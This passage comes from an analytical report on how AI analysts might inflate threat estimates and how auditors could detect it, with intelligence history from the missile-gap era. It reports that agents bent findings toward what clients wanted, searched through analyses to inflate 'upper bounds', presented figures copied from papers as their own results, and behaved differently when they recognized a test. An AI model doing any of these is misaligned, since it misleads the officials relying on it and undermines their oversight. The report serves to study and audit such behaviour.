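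Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change of verdict to its failure to set a decision rule, which states in advance what results would count as support. For example, a rule might require at least four of six estimates to be negative and statistically significant. Eleven of the 20 neutral plans contained such a rule, compared with 8 of the 20 plans written when the agent was asked for supportive results.

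The agent wrote a rule in only three fewer runs under pressure, which is too small a difference to explain 16 extra verdicts of support. None of the 11 neutral runs with a rule found support, but by the paper's counts, at least 6 of the 8 pressured runs with a rule did. The number of conclusions that quoted their rule fell from 10 to 2. Under pressure, the agent often seems to have ignored its rule or chosen one that was easier to satisfy. An agency that required its AI system to state a rule in advance would still have to check that the system followed it.

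Allen and Peterson's models did change their estimates, but the two studies may have measured the same behaviour at different stages. Allen and Peterson recorded the main figure that each response reported, while Alizadeh and colleagues recorded every estimate an agent made during a run. A model that made 50 unbiased estimates and put the one that best suited the client in its summary would look biased in the first study but not in the second.

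An intelligence estimate has key judgments at the front and figures in the body, and a busy official may read only the judgments. When Laird objected to the 1969 estimate on the SS-9, he wanted to remove a paragraph judging Soviet aims, not a count of missiles.

The experiment tested two agents on one question. An earlier draft, *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, warns against reading the result as deliberate deception. Claude Code may simply have followed its instructions. That makes little difference to an official who reads the verdict without seeing the instructions.

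### Asking for the upper bound

An AI analyst may refuse to bend findings when asked bluntly but do so when the request is framed differently. Asher and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents the data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect, then increased the pressure to find one. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarizes the results. The agents refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct. But when asked to report the uncertainty in the findings, they searched systematically through alternative analyses and produced inflated estimates. The estimates were more inflated when the original study's design left more choices open.

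A search of this kind pushes estimates up even if every analysis in it is respectable. In the immigration experiment, a sample of human teams ran an average of 16 analyses each, while Claude Code ran 53. If the errors were independent, as in the earlier example of a buyer who picks the highest of five systems, the highest of 16 estimates would be about 1.8 standard deviations too high on average, and the highest of 53 about 2.3. Analyses of the same data share many of their errors, so the real excess would be smaller. Still, an agent that runs more analyses gives its client more results to choose from, whether the client wants a high estimate or a low one.

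A similar thing could happen when an official asks an intelligence analyst for an upper bound, though this is an analogy, since the agents in the experiment were not estimating military forces. An analyst could rightly refuse an officer's instruction to make the Soviet missile force look bigger, but he would be doing his job if he answered a request for the largest force consistent with the evidence. His answer would become misleading if someone passed it on as the estimate.

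Refusals are therefore a poor guide to whether a system is safe to use. A buyer might ask a model to exaggerate a threat and feel reassured when it declines, but an official who wanted a high figure might never ask that directly. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) makes a related point about p-hacking, which means trying many analyses and reporting one that happens to reach statistical significance. The paper accepts that agents' own caution about p-hacking can be useful, but argues that it cannot provide a statistical guarantee and proposes a mathematical correction instead.

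### When the evidence is thin or missing

Balani and Panda also ran their own experiment, in which the client could ask for criticism as well as good news. They wrote summaries of four invented studies and asked a model to interpret them. One study showed a real effect. Another had an apparent effect that a different variable explained. A third was large enough to detect an effect but found none, and the last was too small to show whether there was one. They paired each summary with each of four instructions and ran every pairing 30 times, which produced 480 responses.

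A second language model compared each response with the correct interpretation and marked whether the factual conclusion had changed and whether the tone had changed. Each cell below gives the percentage of responses with changed facts, followed by the percentage with changed tone.

| What the study showed | Neutral | "Be honest" | Find a signal | Criticize harshly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 3 / 47 | 97 / 100 |
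| An effect that another variable explains | 0 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 13 | 0 / 83 |
| No effect, in a large study | 0 / 0 | 0 / 7 | 0 / 90 | 7 / 100 |
| No clear effect, in a study too small to tell | 3 / 3 | 13 / 7 | 100 / 97 | 70 / 100 |

The model was most likely to reject a sound finding when asked to look only for flaws, which it did in 29 of 30 responses. It was partly following instructions, since it had been told not to give the results the benefit of the doubt. Some of its doubts may also have been reasonable. For instance, it found the effects suspiciously uniform across groups of tasks, and the data were in fact invented.

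When a large study showed no effect but the client wanted a signal, the model never invented one, though its tone changed in 27 of 30 responses. This may be evidence that pressure changes wording before it changes facts, but it is unclear whether the new tone was what the client wanted. A separate check for overly positive framing flagged only 5 of all 480 responses, so at least 22 of those 27 were not flagged.

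When asked to find a signal in the small study, the model got the facts wrong every time, mostly by reporting too confidently that there was no effect, which was the opposite of what the client wanted. The correct answer was that nobody could tell whether there was an effect. Analysts had the same problem in 1959, when they could find no Soviet launch sites outside the test ranges. A model that made the same error then would have reported that no missiles were deployed, which was nearly right but not supported by the evidence available.

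The percentages depend heavily on the judge. Balani and Panda name neither the judge nor the model it judged, and they report no human check of its decisions. The judge also seems to have applied its rules inconsistently. Those rules allowed it to mark a change of tone only if the factual conclusion had stayed essentially the same, yet in the harsh reviews of the real effect it marked at least 29 responses as changed in both tone and facts. The result in the second row, where no instruction changed the facts in any of 120 responses, is more believable. The summary used for that row included a plain explanation of why the apparent effect was false, which seems to have left the model little room to reinterpret it.

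When the evidence needed to answer a question is missing, an analyst should say so. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce results from 54 published papers. Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because data or code were unavailable. The table shows how often the agents recognized that these tasks were impossible.

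| What the agents received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The available data and code | 100% | 100% |
| The same, plus the published paper | 63% | 90% |
| The same, plus the paper and an instruction to match its results | 70% | 60% |

When the agents failed, they tended to use numbers from the paper instead. The study reports that pressure cut Claude Code's score from 100 to 70 percent, but the first score comes from runs without the paper and the second from runs with it. When Claude Code had the paper, it did no worse under pressure, and the instruction seems to have hurt only Codex. The differences are rough because there were ten tasks with three attempts at each.

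The middle row of that table is the most worrying for intelligence work. An agent that can look up last year's estimate might copy its figure when this year's evidence is missing and present it as a new finding, even if nobody pressed it to. The Defense Intelligence Agency's plan to pair agents with its older data could create this situation, although the agency's systems may handle it better than those in the table did.

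### From hospital prices to enemy missiles

None of these experiments asked a model to judge an adversary, so they apply to threat assessment only by analogy. The analogy is closest for the direction of the error. Allen and Peterson's models shifted their findings up or down depending on what the client wanted. A similar model might overstate an enemy's strength to a service that wants missiles and understate it to a command that wants to show it is winning. The leaders Rovner studied similarly pressed for whichever estimate suited their policy.

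An auditor could easily miss this. Suppose an enemy has 100 missiles, and a model estimates 120 in a report for a procurement office and 80 in a report for a field command. The average signed error is zero, so the model looks unbiased, but each client has received a wrong figure that suits it. To detect this, the auditor would have to sort the errors by client, or give the model the same evidence for each client, as in these experiments.

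It is less clear that alarm would appear in the wording before the numbers. Claude Code's verdicts on immigration changed while its estimates stayed the same, but the hospital estimates changed. Which one changes may depend on the form of the report. An analyst can slant the opening judgments of a long report without changing its many figures, but in a briefing built around a single number, that number has to change to please the client.

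Greater ability did not stop the models in Allen and Peterson's experiment from bending their findings, but it doesn't seem to make bending inevitable. The immigration experiment used later versions of two of the models that had shifted strongly on hospital prices. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.7, went along with the request for supportive results almost completely, while Codex, running on GPT-5.5, mostly did not. Both models were capable, so the difference may come from how their developers trained them. If it does, developers could train models to keep their findings stable, and buyers could ask for this.

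Bias in threat assessment could be worse than these experiments suggest. The coding agents inflated their findings most where the study design left the most choices open, and estimates of a rival's plans rest on little evidence and a lot of judgment. Allen and Peterson do not claim, however, that their findings extend to unstructured judgment. The experiments also tested only pressure in the request. If a military service had tuned a model on its officers' ratings, the model might favor the findings the service wanted without being asked, and an outsider who read the request would see nothing wrong.

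The experiments cannot settle whether models bend their findings more than people do. Air Force analysts in 1960 worked under pressure for years, with their careers at stake, while the pressure on the models consisted of a sentence or two. The human teams in the immigration study had their own beliefs, but nobody told them which result to find. Allen and Peterson suggest running a parallel experiment on human analysts. If intelligence officers shifted their findings as much as the models did when a client asked for a particular result, replacing the officers with a model would make assessments neither more biased nor more independent.

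## Tests that could reveal an inflated AI assessment

An official who suspects that a model has inflated a threat usually can't look up the true number, because nobody outside the adversary's government knows it yet. He can compare the model's older estimates with what happened, or change a detail that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the client's name, and see whether the answer changes. There is some evidence about how well the first test works, because researchers have scored human analysts against events several times. Most of the other tests have no published trial on military estimates, and the case for them rests on analogy with experiments on other subjects.

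### Scoring old estimates

In a track-record test, an auditor collects every numerical estimate that a system made in a given period and whose outcome is now known. A complete list prevents an office from leaving out its worst cases. The auditor then calculates the signed error of each estimate and counts how many outcomes fell below the estimate.

Suppose 18 of 20 estimates in an AI's threat assessments turned out to be too high. An honest forecaster who reports medians, meaning numbers as likely to be too high as too low, would expect about 10. The chance that such a forecaster would be too high 18 or more times is the chance of 18 or more heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin, which is 211 in 1,048,576, or about 2 in 10,000.

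The count also implies a loss ratio. By the quantile rule, a system that counts an underestimate as nine times as costly as an overestimate reports a number that should turn out too high 90 percent of the time. Eighteen of 20 is 90 percent, so this system behaves as if its ratio were about 9 to 1. The auditor then compares that ratio with the one the customer declared:

| Declared cost of underestimating to overestimating | Outcomes we would expect below the estimate, out of 20 | Chance of 18 or more |
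|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 10 | 0.02% |
| 3 to 1 | 15 | 9% |
| 9 to 1 | 18 | 68% |
| 19 to 1 | 19 | 92% |

Suppose 18 of 20 outcomes fall below an AI system's estimates. If the customer declared that underestimating a threat is 9 times as bad as overestimating it by the same amount, the excess is the safety margin it asked for. If the customer asked for a central estimate, the estimates were too high. But 20 cases are too few to distinguish a ratio of 9 to 1 from 3 to 1, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the implied ratio runs from about 2 to 1 to about 80 to 1. If the customer had declared 3 to 1 and 36 of 40 outcomes fell below the estimates, an auditor could object with more confidence, because the chance of at least that many would be 1.6 percent.

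These calculations assume that errors are independent, but errors in threat estimates rarely are. Until September 1961, the American agencies' joint forecasts assumed that Moscow would deploy a sizeable force of SS-6 missiles, and this one mistake made all of them too high. Suppose 20 estimates fall into four groups of five, and each group depends on one assumption that makes all five too high or all five too low. An honest forecaster would then overestimate all 20 one time in 16.

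The American forecasts of the 1960s show that the implied ratio can mislead. Wohlstetter (1974) found that the eventual Soviet deployment exceeded the middle of the Secretary of Defense's range in 49 of 51 cases, and the top of the range in 42. Taken literally, this record implies that the Pentagon considered an overestimate more than 24 times as bad as an underestimate. No defence secretary is likely to have thought so. The shared belief that Moscow wanted only a modest force explains the record better. The implied ratio summarizes a set of errors, so an auditor needs other evidence to say what caused them.

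Counting also ignores the size of the errors, and averaging percentage errors introduces an upward bias. An estimate of 100 when the truth is 50 is 100 percent too high, while an estimate of 50 when the truth is 100 is 50 percent too low. These errors average to 25 percent too high, even though the forecaster was wrong by a factor of two in each direction. If the auditor instead averages the logarithm of the estimate divided by the outcome, the two errors cancel.

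### What happened when researchers scored human forecasts

People have wanted a record of how often estimates were right for as long as there have been National Intelligence Estimates. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, a once-secret CIA article, Smith recalls that someone always asked for the score when he lectured, and that his answer was usually vague. Marchio (2016), in *How good is your batting average?*, describes early "post-mortems" on important estimates, which looked for the biggest gaps in what the agencies knew. CIA's *1967's Estimative Record*, a review written five years later, did judge whether estimates had been right. It left out minor judgments and those that were hard to evaluate, and its assessments were, by its own account, unavoidably subjective. Leaving out the unclear judgments is understandable, but it could hide inflation, because a vague warning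 can frighten a reader without ever being wrong.

Canada produced a much better record. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts wrote about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. Barnes directed the analysts' division and had given each verbal term a number, so that "very unlikely" meant 10 percent and "almost certain" meant 90 percent. Mandel wrote in Policy Options that the reports sent to officials left the numbers out, but the division kept them. Two experts from outside the division then determined what had happened.

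The forecasts pointed the right way 94 percent of the time. Their main fault was underconfidence, meaning the analysts gave less extreme probabilities than their accuracy justified. They were most underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. If the analysts were being cautious, they did so by expressing more doubt, whereas the missile-gap estimators had assumed the worst. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) again found good accuracy and underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts.

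The average probability in the 2014 study was within about 0.6 percentage points of the share of events that occurred, so the overall signed error was close to zero. That doesn't rule out threat inflation, because Mandel and Barnes recorded whether each event happened but not whether it was dangerous. If an analyst overestimated the probability of a war by 10 points and underestimated the probability of a peace agreement by 10 points, both errors would overstate the danger, but they would average zero. To find inflation, an auditor has to score every forecast so that a positive error means overstated danger, then average the errors.

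Many judgments also drop out before anyone can score them. The Canadian analysts made 3,881 judgments, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. Of those forecasts, 1,943 had numbers, and 1,562 of these had clear outcomes. After a few more exclusions, the study covered 39 percent of the original judgments.

Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, warn against concluding from the Canadian forecasts that intelligence analysts are generally this good. Their research team had won a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They note that more than half of the Canadian forecasts were almost perfect, which suggests that the questions were easy, and that 96 percent looked less than a year ahead. They also object that the usual accuracy score treats overprediction and underprediction as equally bad, although people usually blame a forecaster more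 for missing a major event than for predicting one that never happens.

American analysts did less well in a smaller study. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, examined 99 forecasts and compared intelligence reports with a prediction market, in which participants bet on events. The analysts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (2019) objects that a market may attract analysts who enjoy forecasting and are better at it, while report writers face more pressure to justify themselves. Comparing a model with an intelligence office would raise a similar problem if the model received only questions with clear-cut answers.

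The largest study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), found a much bigger fault, overconfidence. Friedman collected 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true less than 60 percent of the time. About two-thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering "50 percent" to every question. Reading about this overconfidence for two minutes at the start of the survey clearly improved results.

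The officials Friedman surveyed gave quick answers, mostly about present facts, while managers and colleagues had reviewed the Canadian forecasts. That difference may explain much of the gap between the results. It also suggests that an agency should score a model's first drafts separately from the assessments it issues after review, since the review could remove errors or add them.

### The same evidence for two clients

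A track record can show that estimates ran high without showing why. A paired-tasking test checks for one cause, the client's wishes, and works even if nobody knows the true answer. Allen and Peterson, who used the same design on hospital prices, distinguish it from an ordinary robustness check, in which an analyst tries several defensible methods. A conclusion can stay the same under all of those methods and still change when the work is done for a different client.

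An auditor could run the test on an estimate of enemy missiles as follows:

1. Assemble one folder of evidence and fix the question, such as how many missiles the adversary will most likely have in three years.
2. Write a neutral tasking, and a second one that adds only that the request comes from a missile command preparing its budget.
3. Run each tasking 30 times in separate sessions, so that no answer can influence another.
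4. Compare the two averages.

Suppose the neutral estimates average 50 missiles and those for the missile command average 58, with a standard deviation of 10 in each set. The standard error of the difference is 10 × √(1/30 + 1/30), or about 2.6, so the difference of 8 is about 3 standard errors from zero. A model that ignored the client would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about 3 times in 1,000. The 95 percent confidence interval for the shift runs from roughly 3 to 13 missiles.

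With only 10 runs of each tasking, the same averages would be 1.8 standard errors apart, and the auditor couldn't rule out chance. He would need about 100 runs of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 4 missiles. More runs on one folder would still show only how the model handles that folder, so to learn about the model in general, he would have to repeat the test with many folders and treat the shift in each as one observation.

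A client's words can also contain real information. If the missile command says it believes the adversary has opened a second factory, a sensible analyst might raise the estimate a little. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a condition in which someone other than the user holds the opinion. Suppose the estimates average 50 missiles when nobody gives an opinion, 53 when an unnamed outsider believes in the second factory and 58 when the user does. The increase of 3 may be a fair response to the opinion, but the further 5 depend on who holds it. That difference could still be legitimate if a missile command would know more than an outsider, so the auditor should give the outsider the same expertise but no budget at stake.

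Atwell and colleagues also check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose a model estimates a 20 percent chance that the adversary has a second factory, and estimates that a new railway line is twice as likely if the factory exists as if it doesn't. If the line appears, Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, raises the chance of a second factory to 33 percent. If the model gives a neutral user 33 percent but gives the missile command 55 percent, the second answer contradicts its own assumptions. This check doesn't require a known outcome either, but a model with inflated assumptions could pass it by reasoning consistently from them.

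The paired-tasking test misses any bias that affects both taskings equally. If tuning on missile officers' ratings has led a model to answer 58 no matter who asks, the two averages will match and the model will look neutral. The auditor could detect the bias only by giving the same folder to a version of the model from before the tuning, or to a model that other customers had tuned.

### Changing whose missiles they are

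In a label swap, the auditor keeps the force data the same and changes the owner. For example, the auditor describes a missile factory's floor space, working shifts and recent tests, and asks the AI system how many missiles it could produce in two years. The auditor attributes the factory to an adversary in some runs, and to an ally or the user's own country in others. If the average estimate is 60 for the adversary and 45 for the ally, the adversary label has raised the estimate by a third.

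Changing only the country's name in the evidence works best as a test of capability estimates, because a factory's floor space means the same thing in any country. For estimates of what a country is likely to do, the name carries information about its aims and past conduct, so some difference in the results is reasonable. An auditor who finds a difference would have to read the model's explanations to see what it assumed about each country. For example, a model might assume that an adversary's factory runs two shifts and an ally's runs one, without evidence about either.

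Nobody appears to have published this test with force data. Jensen and colleagues changed the country that a model was advising, but they collected recommendations, not estimates. *The Shibboleth Effect* (Mehmetcik, 2026) comes closest in design, changing only the language of an invented maritime crisis. Six models played it 10 times in English and 10 times in Turkish, and another model scored how coercive their statements were, from 0 to 1. Llama-4's score rose from 0.65 in English to 0.77 in Turkish, Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 0.48 to 0.19, and GPT-4o's hardly changed.

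A label-swap test should avoid two weaknesses of that experiment. Ten games in each language were too few to detect anything but a large effect, and by Mehmetcik's calculation the chance of detecting a medium one was less than one in five. Each model always played the same country. Llama-4 represented a state modelled on Greece, whose rival was modelled on Turkey, so its harsher tone in Turkish may have come partly from the role. An auditor should test every model with every label and not average results across models, because opposite shifts would cancel out.

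A simpler swap reverses the question. Friedman gave some officials a statement and others its opposite. For example, half might be asked whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, and the other half whether Islamic State had killed more than Boko Haram. The average probabilities for the two versions should add up to 100 percent, or slightly less if a tie is possible. Across 280 questions, the average total was 110 percent, and the total exceeded 100 percent on 244 questions, so the officials tended to favor whichever version they were given.

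Friedman suggests that the tendency to overestimate the probability of whichever outcome a question names may contribute to threat inflation. By the definition used here, this would be an honest error unless it served someone's interest. It could still raise many threat estimates, because officials are more likely to ask whether a country is building a bomb than whether it isn't. It is easy to check a model for the same tendency by asking about opposite outcomes in separate sessions. If the model gives a 60 percent chance that an adversary will deploy more than 100 launchers and a 50 percent chance that it will deploy 100 or fewer, the estimates total 110 percent, and the phrasing has added the extra 10 points.

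### Scoring the words apart from the numbers

An assessment can have a moderate figure in the body and an alarming sentence at the top, so an auditor should score the two separately. To score the summary, the auditor removes its figures and asks several readers who have not seen the body what probability the words suggest. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, used a similar method to score forecasts that came without numbers. If the body gives a 30 percent chance of an attack and readers of the summary infer 55 percent, the wording has added 25 percentage points. Scoring both versions in a paired-tasking test this way would show whether the client's wishes affect the words, the figures or both.

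Readers disagree about what words such as "likely" mean, and a reader who already expects a war may infer a higher probability from the same word. The auditor can reduce this problem by having the same readers judge both versions without knowing who the client was. A second language model could judge them faster, but it might share the first one's tendencies. People also lean toward believing what a question proposes even when they answer in words. Statements that the officials in Friedman's study called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time, while those they gave a "remote chance" were true only 12 percent of the time.

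Forecasts that use "could" are especially hard to score. About 16 percent of the forecasts in the Canadian reports used terms such as "could" or "might", which Mandel and Barnes considered too imprecise to translate into a number. These words also make it easy to mistake a statement about capability for a forecast.

An agency could prevent that confusion by refusing any assessment that lacks either a capability estimate or a likely estimate, as Hilsman proposed in 1961. It should obtain the two in separate sessions, because a high worst case might influence the likely figure if the model writes both in the same session. The agency should also track the ratio of the capability estimate to the likely estimate. This ratio is 4.8 for the factory that could make 240 missiles when only 50 would probably be fielded. If most offices received ratios near 5 for similar factories, but one office asking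 for new missiles received estimates of 240 and 200, a ratio of 1.2, the agency should find out why that office's likely estimate was so high.

When an assessment gives both a likely figure and a capability figure, exaggeration is easier to see in the likely one. If the adversary ends up with 50 missiles, that counts against a likely estimate of 200, but it doesn't refute a capability estimate of 240, because the adversary may not have tried as hard as it could. An office that wanted a frightening number could therefore raise the capability estimate and quote only that. The auditor would have to check the estimate's assumptions about factories and workers one by one.

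### Replaying an old case under another name

An auditor can test a model on historical cases without having to wait for the outcome. For example, he could collect only the evidence that American agencies had in February 1960 and change the names and dates. He would then ask the model how many missile launchers "Country A" will have in the middle of each of the next three years. The true answers for 1961, 1962 and 1963 were 4, 38 and 91. Running the case once under a neutral tasking and once for a missile command would show him how far the model's forecasts were too high or too low, and how much the client influenced them.

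The main difficulty is that the model may recognize the case. Many books cover the missile gap, so a model that notices a pause in testing and a leader boasting of mass production may recall that there were hardly any missiles. Its low estimate would then come from memory and reveal little about how it would judge a new adversary.

Mehmetcik invented a sea and its surrounding states to stop models from repeating summaries of real disputes, but the crisis kept the structure of the one in the eastern Mediterranean, which a model might recognize without the names. A stronger check is to write another version in which the evidence supports the opposite conclusion, perhaps by adding clear photographs of 20 launch sites. This should sharply raise the model's estimate, and if it doesn't, the model may be relying on memory instead of the folder. The auditor can also ask the model afterward to identify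 the real case, though a wrong answer wouldn't prove that it hadn't recognized one.

The choice of cases can also bias the result. If an auditor used only famous exaggerations, a model that always gave low answers would score very well. The audit should include cases in which the agencies estimated too low, such as the 1963 forecast of Soviet ICBMs and the 1962 judgment about missiles in Cuba. Cases that are still secret would be harder for a model to recognize, unless its developer had trained it on the archive that contains them.

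### Slow results, reacting adversaries and recognized tests

An agency may replace its model before it can check the model's forecasts of an adversary's forces several years ahead. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for British intelligence bodies, recommends continuous monitoring and a record of each system's inherent bias. A new version of a model would need its own record, because retraining could change its errors.

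An auditor can score short-term forecasts quickly, but inflation may be smallest in them, as it was in the Air Force's forecasts of February 1960. A model that predicts next month's events accurately could still exaggerate the size of the missile force in 2030.

A forecast can also change what it predicts. Suppose a model predicts that an adversary will have 200 missiles, when the adversary would otherwise have built 100. The user's country responds by building more of its own, which alarms the adversary into building 160. The signed error is then +40 instead of +100, so the inflated estimate looks more accurate. Conversely, a correct warning can look like a false alarm if it helps to deter an attack.

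Near misses also make forecasts hard to score. Tetlock and Mellers imagine a forecast about whether Chinese and Japanese forces will have a fatal clash by a certain date. If no clash occurs, a forecaster who gave it a high probability looks wrong, even if one nervous junior officer could have caused it. Scoring estimates of what an adversary already has avoids some of these problems, since a report can't change how many missiles existed last year. But this method doesn't test predictions, and the officials Friedman studied were even more overconfident about predictions than about present facts.

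Tests that vary the client or the label work only if the model responds to them as it would to ordinary requests. Research from 2025 and 2026 indicates that advanced language models can often tell when they are being tested, and that some behave differently when they do. A model might easily recognize a test that uses an invented country and an unusually neat budget request. An auditor could make the test less obvious by taking real requests from an agency's daily work, changing only the client, and running both versions. A model that shifts its estimate in an obvious test would probably do so in ordinary work too, but one that passes might still shift its estimate when it doesn't recognize that it is being tested.

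## Who could run the checks, and what access they would need

To rerun an AI system's estimate, an outsider needs the model, the evidence and the original question, and the office that holds them may not want to share them. Civilians in Washington faced this problem in the 1950s and 1960s, when the CIA, and then a group of Pentagon economists, managed to challenge the armed services' picture of Soviet strength. Their experience suggests what someone checking AI assessments would need.

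### How the CIA gained a say over military forces

Directives kept the CIA out of military intelligence in the early 1950s, but its economists entered the bomber dispute through their work on Soviet defence costs. The U-2 and the Corona satellites then gave the agency evidence that did not come from Air Force analysts. According to Bird and Bird, the Eisenhower administration increasingly asked the CIA to collect missile intelligence, analyse it and pass it to policymakers, and a revised directive let the agency write about more subjects. The Air Force resisted into the 1960s, first by holding back its list of suspected launch sites and later by dissenting after every other agency had joined the consensus. Bird and Bird write that the new consensus gave Washington its first basis in more than seven years for reordering its weapons purchases.

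This account comes from former CIA analysts, who may give the agency too much credit. The CIA's military estimates became accurate only when it had better evidence, so the authority to write them was not enough.

### Counting men instead of divisions

Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, brought in civilian economists to examine the services' plans. Alain Enthoven, formerly of RAND, led their office, later known as Systems Analysis. One of its studies compared the armies of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Western governments justified keeping short-range nuclear weapons in Europe by saying that the Pact had vastly more men, tanks and guns. American Heritage's *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*, a 1980s interview with Enthoven, recounts that the study counted men, tanks and guns directly, instead of divisions, and found the two sides roughly equal.

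Counting divisions instead of men can make that much difference because divisions vary in size. Suppose one alliance has 30 divisions of 18,000 men. Its rival has 90 divisions, but only 30 are at their full strength of 12,000 and the other 60 have 3,000 men each. The rival has three times as many divisions, yet each side has 540,000 men.

Enthoven gives several reasons why the finding gained little acceptance. Officers were used to counting units, and many people thought it safest to overestimate an enemy when in doubt. Some saw a large enemy as a way to get more forces. Others assumed that anyone who called the Soviet army smaller than advertised wanted to disarm America. Enthoven replies that he considered the Soviet Union extremely dangerous, but that the exaggeration weakened NATO because governments that believed they were hopelessly outnumbered saw no point in improving their conventional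 forces. If he is right, inflating a threat can reduce a service's funding as well as increase it.

This is one side's account of the quarrel, and the officers had a better argument than the ones he reports, which is that thinly manned divisions can be filled with reservists. In the example, if the rival calls up enough men to complete its 60 weak divisions, it will have 1.08 million and a lead of two to one. The headcount describes the forces present today, while the division count is closer to a capability estimate. A planner needs to know both, and how much warning he would get. Readers of the official estimates had trouble with this for years. More than one CIA director had asked, "What does all that divisions stuff mean?", according to a 1979 article in the agency's journal *Studies in Intelligence*.

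Systems Analysis also handled uncertainty differently from the missile-gap estimators. McNamara asked for plans to meet the most probable threat, and separate plans in case the threat was greater than expected. In the early 1960s he approved an extra Minuteman missile factory that his staff expected never to use. It insured against a larger Soviet force, and cost much less than building missiles to match a force that might not appear. Because McNamara paid for the safety margin openly, nobody had to hide it in the estimate.

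But the office's influence depended on McNamara. Enthoven recalls that Richard Nixon took office promising to "root out the whiz-kid approach from the Pentagon". Enthoven concludes that independent evaluation works only under a defense secretary who wants it.

### What the civilians had, and what would carry over

The CIA and Systems Analysis could both examine the evidence themselves. The CIA had its photographs, and Enthoven got his analysts cleared to study the basic intelligence data instead of the services' summaries. Adding a second AI model does not replace this access. If an office gives two models the same list of suspected launch sites, both will start from any mistakes in it. A checker needs the raw images and reports, including those the office didn't give the models.

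The civilians could also follow the services' reasoning. Goodpaster could explain the bomber gap to Eisenhower because he could see from the old estimates that they depended on a second factory. A language model will explain its estimate when asked, but the explanation may not describe how it produced the number. The checker therefore has to change an assumption, such as the number of factories, and see whether the estimate changes as the explanation implies.

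An AI-drafted assessment should allow dissents in footnotes, as the old estimates did, and a named person or agency should be responsible for each dissent. Otherwise an editor could treat a dissent as one more variation in the model's output and delete it.

The civilians' budgets did not depend on a high count of Soviet weapons. The CIA did not buy bombers, and Systems Analysis worked for the Secretary of Defense, not for a service. But such independence always depends on the question being examined. In 1969 Secretary Laird himself wanted a paragraph on Soviet aims removed, and an office on his staff would have been badly placed to object. An AI checker who reports to the secretary could examine a service's estimates with some freedom, but would need protection by someone outside the Pentagon to examine the secretary's.

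### The records to ask for

With an AI system, a checker could ask for records that have no close equivalent for a human analyst:

| Record | What a checker could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The tasking, including standing instructions that users don't see | Whether the office asked for a worst case or told the model whom it was serving |
| The tuning data and the ratings of drafts | Whether the examples came from one service, and whether raters favoured high estimates |
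| The versions rejected at purchase, with their trial results | Whether the buyer chose the system with the highest estimates |
| The run logs | How often the office asked, and which answer it kept |
| A preserved copy of the model, with permission to rerun it | Whether the published estimate is typical, and whether it changes with the client |

The records are most useful together. Suppose an office publishes an estimate of 75 missiles. A checker repeatedly reruns the same model on the same evidence and tasking, and the estimates average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. If they follow a bell curve, only about 6 runs in 1,000 would reach 75, but the highest of 100 runs would average about 75. The reruns show that the published figure is unusual, but not why. The log could show that the office ran the model 100 times and kept the highest answer, or that it ran the model once and an analyst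 then raised the figure because of a new report.

The checker should also ask for the results of the whole trial, because the estimates alone can make a reasonable choice look suspicious. If five systems estimated 82, 91, 99, 104 and 124 missiles and the buyer chose the one that gave 124, the choice would look suspicious. It would look much better if that system had also been the most accurate on questions with known answers.

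Tuning data would probably be the hardest record to get, since the agency may classify it and the supplier may treat its methods as trade secrets. Without it, an auditor would have to compare the model with its untuned version, if someone kept a copy.

Agencies would have to arrange access to all these records when they buy the system, because the supplier may later withdraw the model or the contract may end suddenly. In September 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Unless the Pentagon has kept working copies of those models, nobody will be able to rerun any assessment it drafted with them.

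### When every agency uses the same model

Readers of a National Intelligence Estimate take some comfort from the absence of footnotes, because it suggests that several agencies examined a figure and none objected. Suppose four agencies review an inflated draft, and each has a 70 percent chance of noticing the problem. If they work independently, the chance that all four miss it is 0.3 to the fourth power, or less than 1 percent. If all four rely on the same model, and it has the same 70 percent chance of noticing, the chance that they all miss it is 30 percent, but readers would see the same page without footnotes in both cases.

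The same thing happens to numbers. If the errors of *n* agencies have a correlation of *r*, averaging their estimates reduces the random error only as much as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, four agencies are equivalent to 1.6 agencies with unrelated errors. At a correlation of 0.9, they are equivalent to 1.1, so the other three agencies add almost nothing to the first.

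Agencies that share a model could also appear to disagree when neither has made a separate judgment. If the model's estimates vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 10 missiles, two agencies that each run it once will typically differ by about 14. One of them might write a footnote about the difference, and readers could then no longer tell from footnotes whether the agencies really disagree.

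Agencies that use the same company's model could still reach independent judgments if they collected their own evidence and wrote their own taskings. In 1960 the Army and Navy saw much the same data as the Air Force but reached much lower figures because they made different assumptions. Using several companies' models would also help, to the extent that the models don't share errors. An estimate could at least list which model each agency used, and each agency could record its own figure before it consulted a model or saw the others' drafts.

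### Firms that sell the estimate and the weapon

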